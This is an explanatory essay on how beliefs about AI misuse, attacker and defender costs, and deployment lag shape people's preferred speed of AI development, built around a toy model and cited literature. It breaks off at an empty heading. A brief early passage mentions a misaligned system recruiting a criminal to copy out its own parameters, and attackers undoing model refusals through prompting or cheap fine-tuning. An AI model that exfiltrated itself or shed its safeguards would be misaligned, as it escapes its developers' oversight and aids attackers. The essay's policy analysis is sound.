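# How beliefs about AI misuse, attackers and defenders shape the preferred speed of AI development

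## Misuse, the offense-defense balance and the meaning of pace

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how fast developers should build more capable systems. Much of the argument concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The pace people prefer can depend as much on whether they believe AI gives more help to attackers, such as hackers, terrorists and hostile states, or to the people who have to stop them.

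Suppose Nora and Felix both put the chance that researchers can align advanced AI at 80%. Nora expects AI to find the flaws in hospital networks before criminals do, and to shorten the search for vaccines. She thinks each year without such systems leaves hospitals and whole populations without protection they could have had, so she wants development to speed up. Felix expects the same systems to reach extortion gangs, and eventually someone trying to make a pathogen, well before any hospital has updated its software, so he wants development to slow down. Good news about alignment would not settle their disagreement, because both already assume the systems will do what their users ask. They disagree about who those users will be and what defenses everyone else will have by then.

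### Why an aligned system can still do harm

Misuse is the harm that people do when they deliberately use an AI system as a tool, while misalignment is when the system pursues goals that nobody gave it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by who the adversary is, which is the user in misuse and the AI system itself in misalignment. They separate them because vetting customers and watching for suspicious requests can help against misuse but does little against a misaligned system. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, putting cyberattacks and biological weapons under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions". The categories can overlap, as in Shah and colleagues' example of a misaligned system that recruits a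 criminal to help it copy its own parameters out of the developer's computers.

Solving alignment would not by itself prevent misuse, because the definition of alignment refers to both developers and users, who want different things when a user misuses the system. A system that follows its user will help an attacker, while one that follows its developer will refuse if the developer trained it to refuse well enough that a determined user can't get around the training.

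Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make the stronger claim that progress on alignment may increase the risk of misuse. They discuss artificial general intelligence, hypothetical AI that surpasses people at practically all intellectual work. Anyone using such a system to carry out a long and harmful plan needs it to stick to the plan, which a misaligned system can't be relied on to do. They concede that the increased risk does not follow from the definition of alignment, since a system could be aligned with the interests of every being whose interests count morally, including any potential victims. They therefore consider how companies align models in practice, which is by training them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to an attacker, and only the harmlessness training counters this. Attackers write prompts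 that set these aims against one another, and a small amount of further training can cheaply undo a model's refusals. They also cite a concession in the 2022 paper on constitutional AI that this method, in which a language model supplies the training feedback in place of people, makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

How much this matters depends on who holds the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set by training, so anyone can run it and remove its safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse, since it puts every user in roughly the developer's position. A company that keeps the model on its own servers has more options. Shah and colleagues list training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, and guarding the parameters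 against theft. Removing a dangerous capability altogether would be better, but they report that this has so far proved elusive. In case attackers get through anyway, they also propose using AI to harden society, for example by patching critical infrastructure quickly. Nora is counting on that last remedy, and whether it can work depends largely on the relative cost of attack and defense.

### The balance as a ratio of costs

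The offense-defense balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. The idea comes from security studies, where scholars used it to explain why war is more likely in some periods than others. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a state must spend $3 million to overcome a neighbor that has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1, which favors defense, while a balance of 1:2 would favor offense.

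Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, extended the definition to cyberattacks and asked how AI would affect the balance. (They invert the ratio, so a larger number means an easier attack. The ratios here keep the attacker's cost first.) They depart from the older literature mainly by letting the ratio change with the amount both sides spend, which matters a good deal for AI.

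AI affects the ratio through uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. The word has no settled use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research organization RAND counts any gain in human performance, that the UK's AI Safety Institute uses the term when bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has applied it to the difference between one version of a model and the next. RAND's broad sense is the most useful here because defenders get uplift too. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) similarly treats the underlying capability as neutral until someone's intentions make it risky.

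Uplift is harder to measure than to define. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes dividing performance with AI by performance without it. A person who completes two steps of a procedure alone and six with AI has an uplift of 3. But if a novice can't complete any steps alone, the divisor is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, whether the novice completes one step with AI or all of them. Recording success at several points along a procedure, as the laboratory study advises, avoids this problem and seems a better guide to how close someone came to finishing.

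Suppose now that AI gives attackers and defenders exactly the same uplift. One might expect the balance to stay where it was. Garfinkel and Dafoe show why it need not, with a model of the search for unknown flaws in software. Take a program with ten such flaws. Each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the two sides search at random, and the attacker profits only from flaws that the defender has missed. With attacker effort *A* and defender effort *D*, neither above ten, the attacker can expect

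*A* × (10 − *D*) / 10

usable flaws. If each side spends one unit, that comes to 0.9. If AI raises both sides to five units, it comes to 2.5, so equal uplift has helped the attacker. At nine units each it is back to 0.9, and at ten it is zero, because the defender has found everything. The cost ratio tells the same story. To expect one usable flaw, the attacker must spend about 1.1 times what the defender spends when the defender's effort is one unit, 0.4 times as much when it is five, and 1.1 times as much again when it is nine.

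Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Under this pattern, Felix is right about the early part of the curve and Nora about the late part, but it doesn't show where on the curve the world is now. The simple version also assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which would favor the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* still described the future balance in cybersecurity as unclear.

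### Why there is more than one balance

Even a well-measured ratio describes only one kind of attack, target and attacker. The blog The Course Correct illustrates this with invented countries whose weapons stay the same in all three of its cases. Seizing half of a mountainous neighbor costs the invader three times what the defense costs. Seizing all of it might bring the ratio to 1:1, because there are too few defenders to hold the whole territory. Invading a more exposed country might bring it to 1:2.

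Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, observe that a single AI system can favor offense in one domain and defense in another. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, note that a person can launch a cyberattack from a laptop, while making a new bioweapon requires access to a laboratory. Remedies also differ between domains. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, publicly disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders, but publishing AI research may not.

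Within cybersecurity, the defender matters as much as the method of attack. Murphy and Stone distinguish "leading-edge" organizations, such as large technology companies, which invest heavily in security and can act on new techniques, from "trailing-edge" organizations, which run old software and have few security staff. Many trailing-edge organizations have escaped attack so far because skilled criminals are scarce and have had better uses for their time. AI that replaces some of that skill would remove this protection, but it would not weaken the defenses of a company like Google. Nora could therefore be right about Google while Felix is right about a small hospital, even if they are both considering the same model in the same year.

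### Deployment lag and head start

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw no longer counts once the defender has found it. In practice, someone then has to write a fix, and every organization that runs the software has to install it. Deployment lag is the time between a protective capability becoming possible and being in place where people need it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises this lag as a central doubt about AI-assisted defense, since better tools may exist in theory but not spread in time when so many organizations struggle with basic security practices.

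Some figures from Britain give a sense of the problem. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, meanwhile, put the time available for dealing with a flaw after its disclosure at a matter of days in some cases. A two-week rule would be too slow for those cases, and most businesses did not have even that. (A business without a written rule may of course still update promptly, so the survey is only a rough guide to the lag itself.)

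A head start is the time during which defenders can use a capability before attackers can. Suppose a developer gives a flaw-finding model to the makers of hospital software three months before anyone else can use it. If the makers and the hospitals together need five months to find the flaws, fix them and install the fixes, the hospitals are exposed for two months to attackers with the same model. Defenders can gain a head start from a staged release, or because attackers lack money and skill. It ends when the developer releases the model to everyone, a thief copies the parameters, or someone publishes an equally good open-weight model.

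Faster AI development could shorten the lag if AI does the slow parts of defense, but it could also shorten the head start if rivals catch up sooner. The same belief about attackers and defenders can therefore favor faster or slower development, depending on which shrinks more.

### Four things that people call pace

When Felix says that AI should slow down, he could mean any of four things.

One meaning of pace is the growth of frontier capability, or what the most capable models can do. Another is release, the decision about who may use a model. Each can easily change without the other. Corsi and colleagues cite GPT-4, which was available at first only to approved developers and then gradually to others. This staged release changed who could use the model without changing what it could do. Corsi and colleagues also warn that restricting access keeps a model from unapproved defenders as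 well as from attackers.

Capability also spreads to cheaper and open-weight models, and it can keep spreading even when frontier models stop improving. Developers can use distillation, for example, to transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one that runs on modest hardware. For Felix, the pace of this spread may matter most, because an extortion gang needs only a model that is good enough and will not refuse its requests.

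Finally, organizations can install defenses faster even if nobody trains another model. In the UK figures that Murphy and Stone cite, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password and needs no AI. Other defenses do depend on more advanced models, since a hospital cannot fix a flaw that only a future model will be able to find.

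Nora wants hospitals to install defenses faster, and Felix wants dangerous capabilities to spread more slowly. These goals are compatible, but the two disagree about how fast frontier AI should advance. Nora thinks the protection she wants requires models that don't exist yet, while Felix thinks attackers will get each new model before hospitals have finished installing the protection the last one made possible.

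## How beliefs about attackers and defenders change the preferred speed

A small model can show how Nora and Felix hold the same view of alignment but opposite views about speed. It helps us see which beliefs affect the preferred speed and roughly how much. Its numbers are invented, so we can't use it to work out how fast AI should advance.

### Two risks that pull in opposite directions

Suppose AI capability has to rise by *K* units before the world has tools good enough to keep misuse under control, and that developers add *s* units a year. This takes *K*/*s* years. In the meantime, people face a standing risk, meaning one that accrues each year until the protection exists. If that risk is *h* per year, it adds up to *hK*/*s* over the whole period. Nora wants to hurry because doubling the speed halves this total.

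Felix is thinking of a transition risk, which comes from the transition itself. Defenders trail attackers by a net delay of *N* years (the deployment lag minus the head start, or zero if the head start is longer). Capability rises by *sN* units in that time, so attackers always use models *sN* units beyond what current defenses can handle. Suppose this gap creates a yearly risk of *k*(*sN*)². One reason to square the gap is that a wider gap gives attackers more methods that nobody can counter and makes each method more damaging. The transition takes *K*/*s* years, so the total risk is *kN*²*Ks*, which rises with speed.

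The total is

*hK*/*s* + *kN*²*Ks*

and it is smallest when the two parts are equal, at a speed of

*s*\* = √(*h*/*k*) / *N*.

Let *K* = 4, *h* = 0.01 and *k* = 0.0025 for both people. Nora thinks defenders trail by half a year, so her best speed is 4. Felix thinks they trail by two years, so his is 1. The units are arbitrary, so these speeds show only that Nora wants to go four times as fast as Felix. Nora expects a total risk of 0.02 at her own speed and 0.0425 at Felix's. Felix expects 0.08 at his own speed and 0.17 at Nora's, so each thinks the other's choice would roughly double the risk.

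(These totals are sums of yearly risks, which slightly overstate the probability of a catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the conversion: a total of *H* means a probability of 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so Felix's 0.17 is about 16%.)

The best speed doesn't depend on the distance *K*. Someone who thinks adequate protection is very far off should expect more harm along the way, but that is no reason to prefer a different pace. A constant delay also doesn't make defenders fall further and further behind, since the gap in the model stays at *sN* throughout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly points out that responses can take longer than the interval between new capabilities without widening the gap between capability and control.

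Someone who thinks Nora's and Felix's delays of half a year and two years are equally likely should choose a speed of about 1.4, which is much nearer to Felix's. The total depends on the square of the delay, so the longer delay counts for more. Someone who expects to learn which delay is right could also start cautiously and adjust. Gan mentions a related 2026 result by Koh and Sanguanmoo, in which a speed limit that adapts gives the best worst-case guarantee across the ways people might learn about a technology's dangers.

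### When slowing down makes no difference

The conclusion depends heavily on squaring the gap. If the yearly risk from the gap were only proportional to it, at *k* × *sN*, the total over *K*/*s* years would be *kNK*, which doesn't depend on speed. Going twice as fast would double that yearly risk but halve the number of years. Only the standing risk would still depend on speed, so faster would always be better. Even if Felix were right that defenders trail by two years, and expected four times as much harm from the delay as Nora does, he would have no reason to slow down.

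This version is close to an older distinction in existential risk research, which the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in some condition, such as living on a planet that asteroids may hit, and it grows with the time spent there. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition, and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. Standing risk is state risk, but the transition risk that worries Felix is a step risk only in the proportional version. His argument also needs the claim that a faster step is more dangerous.

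If attackers rob hospitals one at a time and each loss is separate, harm should be about proportional to the gap. But if fifty hospitals go down in the same week, their neighbors can't take the patients and the few available security firms can't get to them all, so harm grows faster than the gap. The same happens when an outbreak exceeds the capacity to trace and treat it. The exact exponent matters less than whether it exceeds 1. For any exponent above 1, there is a best speed, and it is inversely proportional to *N*, so Felix still wants to go a quarter as fast as Nora.

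Slowing down can also help if someone uses the extra time to reduce the risk. In Gan's model of loss of control over AI, the step hazard depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast, so slowing alone only adds months of state hazard. Delay is worthwhile in Gan's analysis because of safety research, which reduces the hazard of every later AI model. In one scenario, a policy that puts spare computing power into such research leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, against 75% at full speed, and reduces the value customers get from five years of AI services by 13%. These figures are calibrated to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. But the same reasoning applies to misuse. Nora and Felix's model assumes that defenders keep working at their usual rate while developers slow down. If hospitals treat a slower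 pace as permission to put off their updates, *N* grows and much of the benefit disappears.

### *Existential Risk and Growth*

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make the case for speeding up technology as a whole. They consider only existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In their simplest model, the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. Technology passes through each level once, so faster progress means less time at each, just as in the *hK*/*s* term. If the hazard eventually falls fast enough for its total over all time to be finite, acceleration raises the chance of survival. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping is a mistake in this model because the hazard then stays at its current level forever. They imagine a shock that sends the world back to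 1924. Each year might be safer than today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

Nothing in that model explains why the hazard should ever fall, so they add a policymaker who can give up some consumption for safety. As people get richer, they value an extra dollar of consumption less and survival more, so the policymaker gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard first rises and then falls, even though each new technology would be dangerous without safety measures. In their simulation, the hazard today is about 0.1% a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ahead ten years at once adds about 0.7 percentage points to that chance. The result requires the value of extra consumption to decline quickly enough with wealth, and policy to be optimal by the policymaker's own standards. They cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual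 policy is far from optimal.

The conclusion also applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up, including protections. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves with time, regardless of how fast technology grows. The hazard after *t* years is the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)². If technology grows like (1 + *t*) to the power 0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows like (1 + *t*) to the power 1.5, the total is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

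I think Nora and Felix disagree most about this counterexample. Felix believes that the pace of hospital budgeting, staff training and vaccine trials doesn't depend on the pace of AI, while Nora expects AI to speed them up as well. If doubling the speed of AI also halves the net delay, the gap *sN* stays the same, and faster progress reduces both kinds of risk. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the same issue about AI systems that speed up AI research. It treats as a key question whether automation affects how far defenders can deploy capabilities useful to both attackers and defenders, such as finding software flaws, before harmful uses spread. The answer may well differ between cybersecurity and biology because the slow steps are different in each.

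Trammell and Aschenbrenner also study risk that comes from developing technology, using a hazard that rises with the rate of progress raised to some power. Without a policy response, acceleration lowers the total risk if the power is below 1, leaves it unchanged if the power is exactly 1, and raises it if the power is above 1. The gap term in Nora and Felix's model squares the speed, so it falls in the last group. An optimal policy response moves the threshold above 1, at least once society is already making sacrifices for safety, partly because some precautions cover many dangers at once. For example, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens helps against every risky experiment under way, while protective equipment has to be bought for each laboratory separately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard the overall effect of acceleration on this kind of risk as ambiguous.

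In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) frame the result as a best speed and conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, adds that this rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but stays above zero as long as any state risk exists. The formula for *s*\* has both properties, so it doesn't support a permanent stop, and it doesn't support unlimited speed unless *N* or *k* is zero.

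### Why the danger might pass

The model assumes that protection becomes sufficient at some level of capability. Garfinkel and Dafoe give a reason to expect this for at least some kinds of attack. The offensive-then-defensive scaling in their flaw-finding model can also appear in other kinds of conflict, and they give four conditions that together produce it. First, a defender who fully covers a point of attack can stop nearly everything there. Second, a defender who invests enough can fully cover every point. Third, if the defender invests less than that, the attacker can find a gap worth using. Fourth, the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

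A ground invasion can meet these conditions because a border has a finite length. When both armies are small, the attacker can concentrate on a thinly defended stretch of the border, but once both are large enough, no stretch is thinly defended.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet them. If each interceptor stops its target nine times out of ten, an average of one missile gets through when each side fires ten, and ten get through when each side fires a hundred. To reverse this, the defender would need something like a wall of interceptors around the target, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is practical because the interceptors would interfere with one another. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Nora can therefore cite their result for software, with some caution, but for biology she would have to show that defenders could cover all the important routes of attack.

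Their model has only one round, so it leaves out the delay that Felix cares about. To add one, suppose that AI raises the effort of both sides by *s* units a year in the earlier example of a program with ten flaws. If every fix works immediately, doubling the speed halves the time that users spend exposed. If fixes instead take effect two years late, and one usable flaw open for one year counts as one flaw-year, the total is about 28.5 flaw-years at a speed of 1, about 22 at a speed of 2, and 20 at a speed of 5 or more. Going faster helps less and less, but it never raises the total. However, if the harm grows with the square of the number of flaws open at once, the total harm is about 107 at a speed of 0.5, 81 at 1.5 and 133 at 5. A delay is therefore an argument for going slower only if many flaws open at once do more harm than the same flaws spread over time, which is the same form of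 result as in the simpler model.

### How much danger there is in waiting

The preferred speed depends on the square root of the standing risk *h*, so a person would have to change their estimate of *h* sixteenfold to change their preferred speed fourfold, while a fourfold change in *N* is enough. People's estimates of *h* differ by far more than a factor of sixteen, largely because they count different harms.

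*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers a case in which natural disasters are the only existential risk apart from AI. In that case, delaying superintelligence by a year reduces the risk from AI by about 1% and adds only 0.0001% of natural risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure of 0.1% a year, which covers existential catastrophes that people cause, is a thousand times that natural risk. If everything else in the formula stayed the same, the higher figure would support a speed about 32 times as high.

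Bostrom's work shows how much the choice of harms can matter. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of his book, he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI, which is largely why he did not welcome fast progress in computer hardware. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best course under many settings of his models is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

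None of these estimates is about misuse, and it would be a mistake to combine one in the formula with a *k* that measures something else. If Nora counts every ransomware attack and seasonal epidemic in *h*, Felix's side of the formula has to include the ordinary crimes the gap makes possible, as well as the catastrophes.

The speed can change during the journey, as it does in Bostrom's late pause. The formula for *s*\* applies separately at each level of capability. If *k* is a quarter as large in the first half of the journey as in the second, the best speed in the first half is twice as high.

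### Adding the risk of misalignment

So far neither person has counted any cost of speed for alignment. Suppose both believe that faster development leaves less time to make AI systems reliable, and that this adds 0.03*s* to the total. The best speed becomes

*s*\* = √( *hK* / (*kN*²*K* + 0.03) ).

Nora's preferred speed falls from 4 to about 1.11, and Felix's falls from 1 to about 0.76. She still wants to go about 1.5 times as fast as he does, down from four times. Nora gives up much more speed because she had so little reason for caution before. If the alignment cost were ten times as large, the two would choose about 0.36 and 0.34, so their disagreement about attackers would barely affect their choices. Beliefs about misuse therefore matter a great deal for people who think alignment is nearly solved, or that speed has little effect on it, and matter least for those who most fear misalignment.

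### If protection never suffices

The formula doesn't apply to someone who thinks attackers will keep the advantage at every level of capability. On that view, the danger doesn't end at any *K*, so faster development would only bring a permanently more dangerous world sooner.

Suppose the risk is 1% a year now and will rise to 2% a year, and stay there, once capability has increased by four units. Ignoring the gap term, the annual risks over the next fifty years add up to 0.99 at a speed of 4 units a year, 0.96 at a speed of 1, and 0.50 if development stops before the dangerous level. Slowing down gives three more years at the lower risk, which helps, but whether anyone can stop matters far more. A person with this belief should put most of their effort into keeping particular capabilities out of reach, and treat the general pace of AI as secondary.

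Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also allows for this case. Catastrophe comes eventually at any speed, but acceleration can bring it closer. If it raises a constant yearly risk from 1% to 2%, for example, the expected wait falls from 100 years to 50. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a comparable result for takeover by AI, in a model where growth raises the yearly risk of extinction and nobody does anything to reduce it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that if some background risk of extinction never goes away, people should eventually deploy a superintelligent system however dangerous it is, because any chance of survival is better than certain extinction. That argument only works if a successful deployment removes the background risk, which a person who expects offense to win for good denies.

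There is little evidence for such a permanent advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. This is equally consistent with a permanent advantage and with the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern.

AI may also change the balance between attack and defense very little. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* describes Maxwell Tabarrok's argument for this, which is that both have improved enormously in cybersecurity and biosecurity over the past century without much change in the balance. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects to part of his evidence, a long-run graph of deaths in conflict, because such deaths don't measure the balance. That seems right to me, since a balance that favored attackers could still produce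 few deaths if they had little reason to attack. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* denies that technologies have a fixed balance of their own, because their effects depend largely on strategy and geopolitics. On that view, *k* depends partly on governments, and diplomacy could lower it without any change in the speed of AI.

| Belief | What it means in the model | Speed it supports |
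|---|---|---|
| Defense wins soon | *N* is close to zero, so attackers have almost no gap to use | Fast, with alignment setting the limit |
| Defense wins after a dangerous transition | *N* is large and protection suffices only at the end | Moderate, and slowest where the gap is most dangerous, if harm grows faster than the gap; fast if harm is only proportional to it |
| Offense wins for good | No level of capability ends the danger | Stop short of the dangerous capabilities, or go slowly if stopping is impossible |
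| Little changes | Progress neither removes the standing risk nor opens much of a gap | None in particular; alignment and other concerns decide |

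## The argument for building protective AI quickly

Nora believes that AI can protect people, but plenty of those who want to slow down believe that too. To conclude that developers should advance the frontier faster, she needs four premises:

1. Dangerous capability will reach attackers whatever careful developers do.
2. Good protection needs AI at or near the frontier.
3. People will install the protection in time.
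4. No slower route protects as well.

The argument for building protective AI quickly depends on four assumptions. The first is that careful developers can't keep a capability away from attackers. If they could, waiting for the matching protection would do little harm. The second is that newer models are better for defense than older tools. The third is that people will install the defenses, which don't help otherwise. The fourth is that restrictions or ordinary security spending wouldn't protect people as well. If they would, building quickly would be an unnecessary risk.

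### Speeding up everything, or only protection

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, defended the general version of the argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He accepted that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments would use AI, and noted that most of what they might do with it is already a crime. He proposed using AI for defense, including against hackers and pathogens, and letting companies build it as fast as they can. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has similarly argued that good AI will defeat bad AI because defenders will have better systems than attackers.

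On this view nobody has to choose which protective technologies to build, because general progress produces them. That is most plausible where the two sides' systems meet directly, for example when a large email provider filters scam messages. It is less plausible for a thousand small hospitals, because an extortion gang only has to find one that hasn't set up its model, even if the average hospital has a better model than the gang. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* adds that during very fast progress a small difference in intelligence could produce a very large difference in offensive power, so offense might win at some point. Speed would then help only if defenders were ahead at that point.

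The selective version of the argument favors speeding up protective technologies in particular. It goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed differential technological development in 2002. He argued that people should try to delay dangerous technologies and hasten those that reduce risk, so that a defense exists before the attack it is meant to stop. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed this into a principle for governments and funders in their 2022 paper *Differential Technology Development*. They distinguish safety technologies, which make a risky technology itself less dangerous; defensive technologies, which limit the harm it can do to others; and substitutes, which offer similar benefits at lower risk. For instance, refusal training for a language model would be a safety technology, and an air filter that removes pathogens would be a defensive one.

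Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, brought the idea to a much larger audience. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) called his version d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. Fortune (2023) described the 10,000-word essay as a response to a manifesto by Andreessen. Buterin illustrated the difference between their views with a person standing on a road with a bear behind them. For the plain accelerationist, the only road leads somewhere good, and the only mistake is to go slowly. Buterin's version has the same bear, which is much like the standing risk that worries Nora, but the road forks and one branch leads somewhere terrible.

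Buterin also differs from LeCun on who should hold the defenses. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he wrote that he wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He prefers tools that are better at protecting than destroying, whoever owns them.

### What Buterin wants to build

In a 2024 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Buterin sorted defenses into four categories, two of which concern the physical world. One of these, large-scale physical defense, covers war and the collapse of supplies. He is wary of weapons, because a technology built for one deserving army may soon be used by a different one. He puts more weight on resilience, such as satellite internet, local solar power and local food production, because in projections of a serious nuclear war, broken supply chains cause most of the deaths, rather than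 blasts and radiation.

Small-scale physical defense means defense against disease. In the interview, Buterin imagined a pathogen that kills 45% of the people it infects and spreads from each patient to 18 others. Monitoring wastewater and social media would detect it early. Air filters or ultraviolet light would clear the virus from a room in about a minute instead of an hour, which might reduce the number of people each patient infects to nine or fewer. People could then give themselves nasal vaccines.

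These measures would have to work very well. At nine new infections per patient, those other than filters would still have to prevent about 89% of transmission to stop the outbreak from growing. In Buterin's story set in 2042, a pandemic dies out because 60% of people put on a mask when their pocket air tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. Even if those people never caught or spread the disease, and everyone mixed at random, this would make the pandemic shrink only if filtered air had already cut new infections per patient to below 2.5.

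The other two categories concern information. Cyber defense deals with cases where any reasonable person would agree who the attacker is. It includes encryption, software with mathematically proven properties, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show, for instance, that they are a real and unique person without revealing which one. Information defense deals with scams and misinformation, where people often disagree about who is deceiving whom. Buterin's favorite example is Community Notes on the social network X, which highlights corrections that people with opposing politics agree are helpful.

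Some of this work has backers. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, ran a program for defensive acceleration in 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, it offered 12 weeks of living expenses in exchange for an option to invest $250,000. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense aims to "advance defensive acceleration in biology", as quoted in *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*.

A funder still has to decide what counts as defensive. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) expects this to be surprisingly difficult. Many nuclear powers describe their weapons as defensive, and a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, although nobody would call the vaccine an offensive technology. In comments to Big Think, the economist Glen Weyl objected by asking, "Defensive of who, from what?" Buterin has seen a related problem at Ethereum, where people respond to his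 essays mostly by describing what they were already doing as part of his vision.

The difficulty is smaller for some items on Buterin's list than for others. An air filter is hard to use in an attack, whereas a model that finds software flaws can help whoever runs it, including attackers. The technologies a funder can most safely call defensive therefore tend to depend least on advanced AI. Nora and Felix can both support nearly everything on the list without wanting the frontier to move any faster.

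### Will attackers get the capability anyway?

Buterin gives two reasons to think they will. The first is that whoever cheats most on a slowdown gets ahead, unless a totalitarian government enforces it. The second is that computing keeps getting cheaper. He guesses that in about five years a laptop will be able to do what a supercomputer can do today. He concedes that restraint can work for a while, and cites the success of nuclear non-proliferation so far.

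Nielsen is more hopeful about restraint. People have given up or restricted asbestos, leaded products and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, even where large industries profited from them. AI models seem harder to control than any of these, since an inspector can find an asbestos ceiling much more easily than a copied file. But the examples are evidence against the assumption that every profitable technology spreads to everyone who wants it.

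Even if the capability always spreads, Nora's argument still requires that when attackers get it be largely independent of when careful developers reach it. If cheap models follow the frontier by five years, and developers reach some capability in 2027 instead of 2030, attackers will have it in 2032 instead of 2035. Hospitals get five years to prepare either way, although they can use the protective side of the capability three years sooner.

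The premise is more useful to Nora when attackers can develop the capability themselves, as a hostile state with its own AI program might. If that state will have the capability in 2032 regardless of what others do, developers who reach it in 2027 instead of 2030 give hospitals five years to prepare instead of two.

### Does protection need frontier AI?

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* proposes that, to hold off misaligned AI indefinitely, a defensive AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the systems it defends against, though perhaps at a higher or lower level. Similar reasoning applies when a person directs the attacking system. For example, a hospital that scans its software with a model two generations old may miss flaws that an attacker would find with a newer one.

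Nora's argument is strongest for software. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin imagined an open-source bug finder of unlimited ability. Attackers would have it too, but every programmer would run it and fix the flaws before releasing any code. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this is the extreme case where defenders have found every flaw. Buterin said in 2024 that such a future felt very far away, though he added that AI can go from no ability to superhuman ability within five years. His scenario also fits new code better than the old equipment in a hospital basement, which somebody has to update or replace.

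Defenders don't always need the attacker's skills, however. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, mathematically proved that it behaves as specified, which rules out large classes of attack. This work is quite different from finding and exploiting a flaw, and they did it without a frontier model. Air filters are an even clearer example, because they remove particles regardless of the pathogen designer's skill.

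The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that AI might favor defense when machines attack machines and offense when machines attack people, because engineers can change a flawed program almost at will but can't rewrite the human body. He added that clean air weakens this argument, since it protects people without changing them. Buterin thought much would depend on the pathogen. If an attacker makes small changes to the virus that causes COVID, existing wastewater tests and vaccines give defenders a start. Defending against arbitrary new pathogens is much harder, and advanced AI may well matter there. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that attack and defense are asymmetric in biology but that future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense.

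So the premise is fairly strong for finding flaws in software, plausible for designing treatments against unfamiliar pathogens, and weak for filters, masks and stockpiles. In the same interview, Buterin complained that governments were neglecting a range of basic protections against disease that would cost "maybe at most $5 billion", and faster development of frontier AI would not fix that neglect.

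### Will the protection arrive in time?

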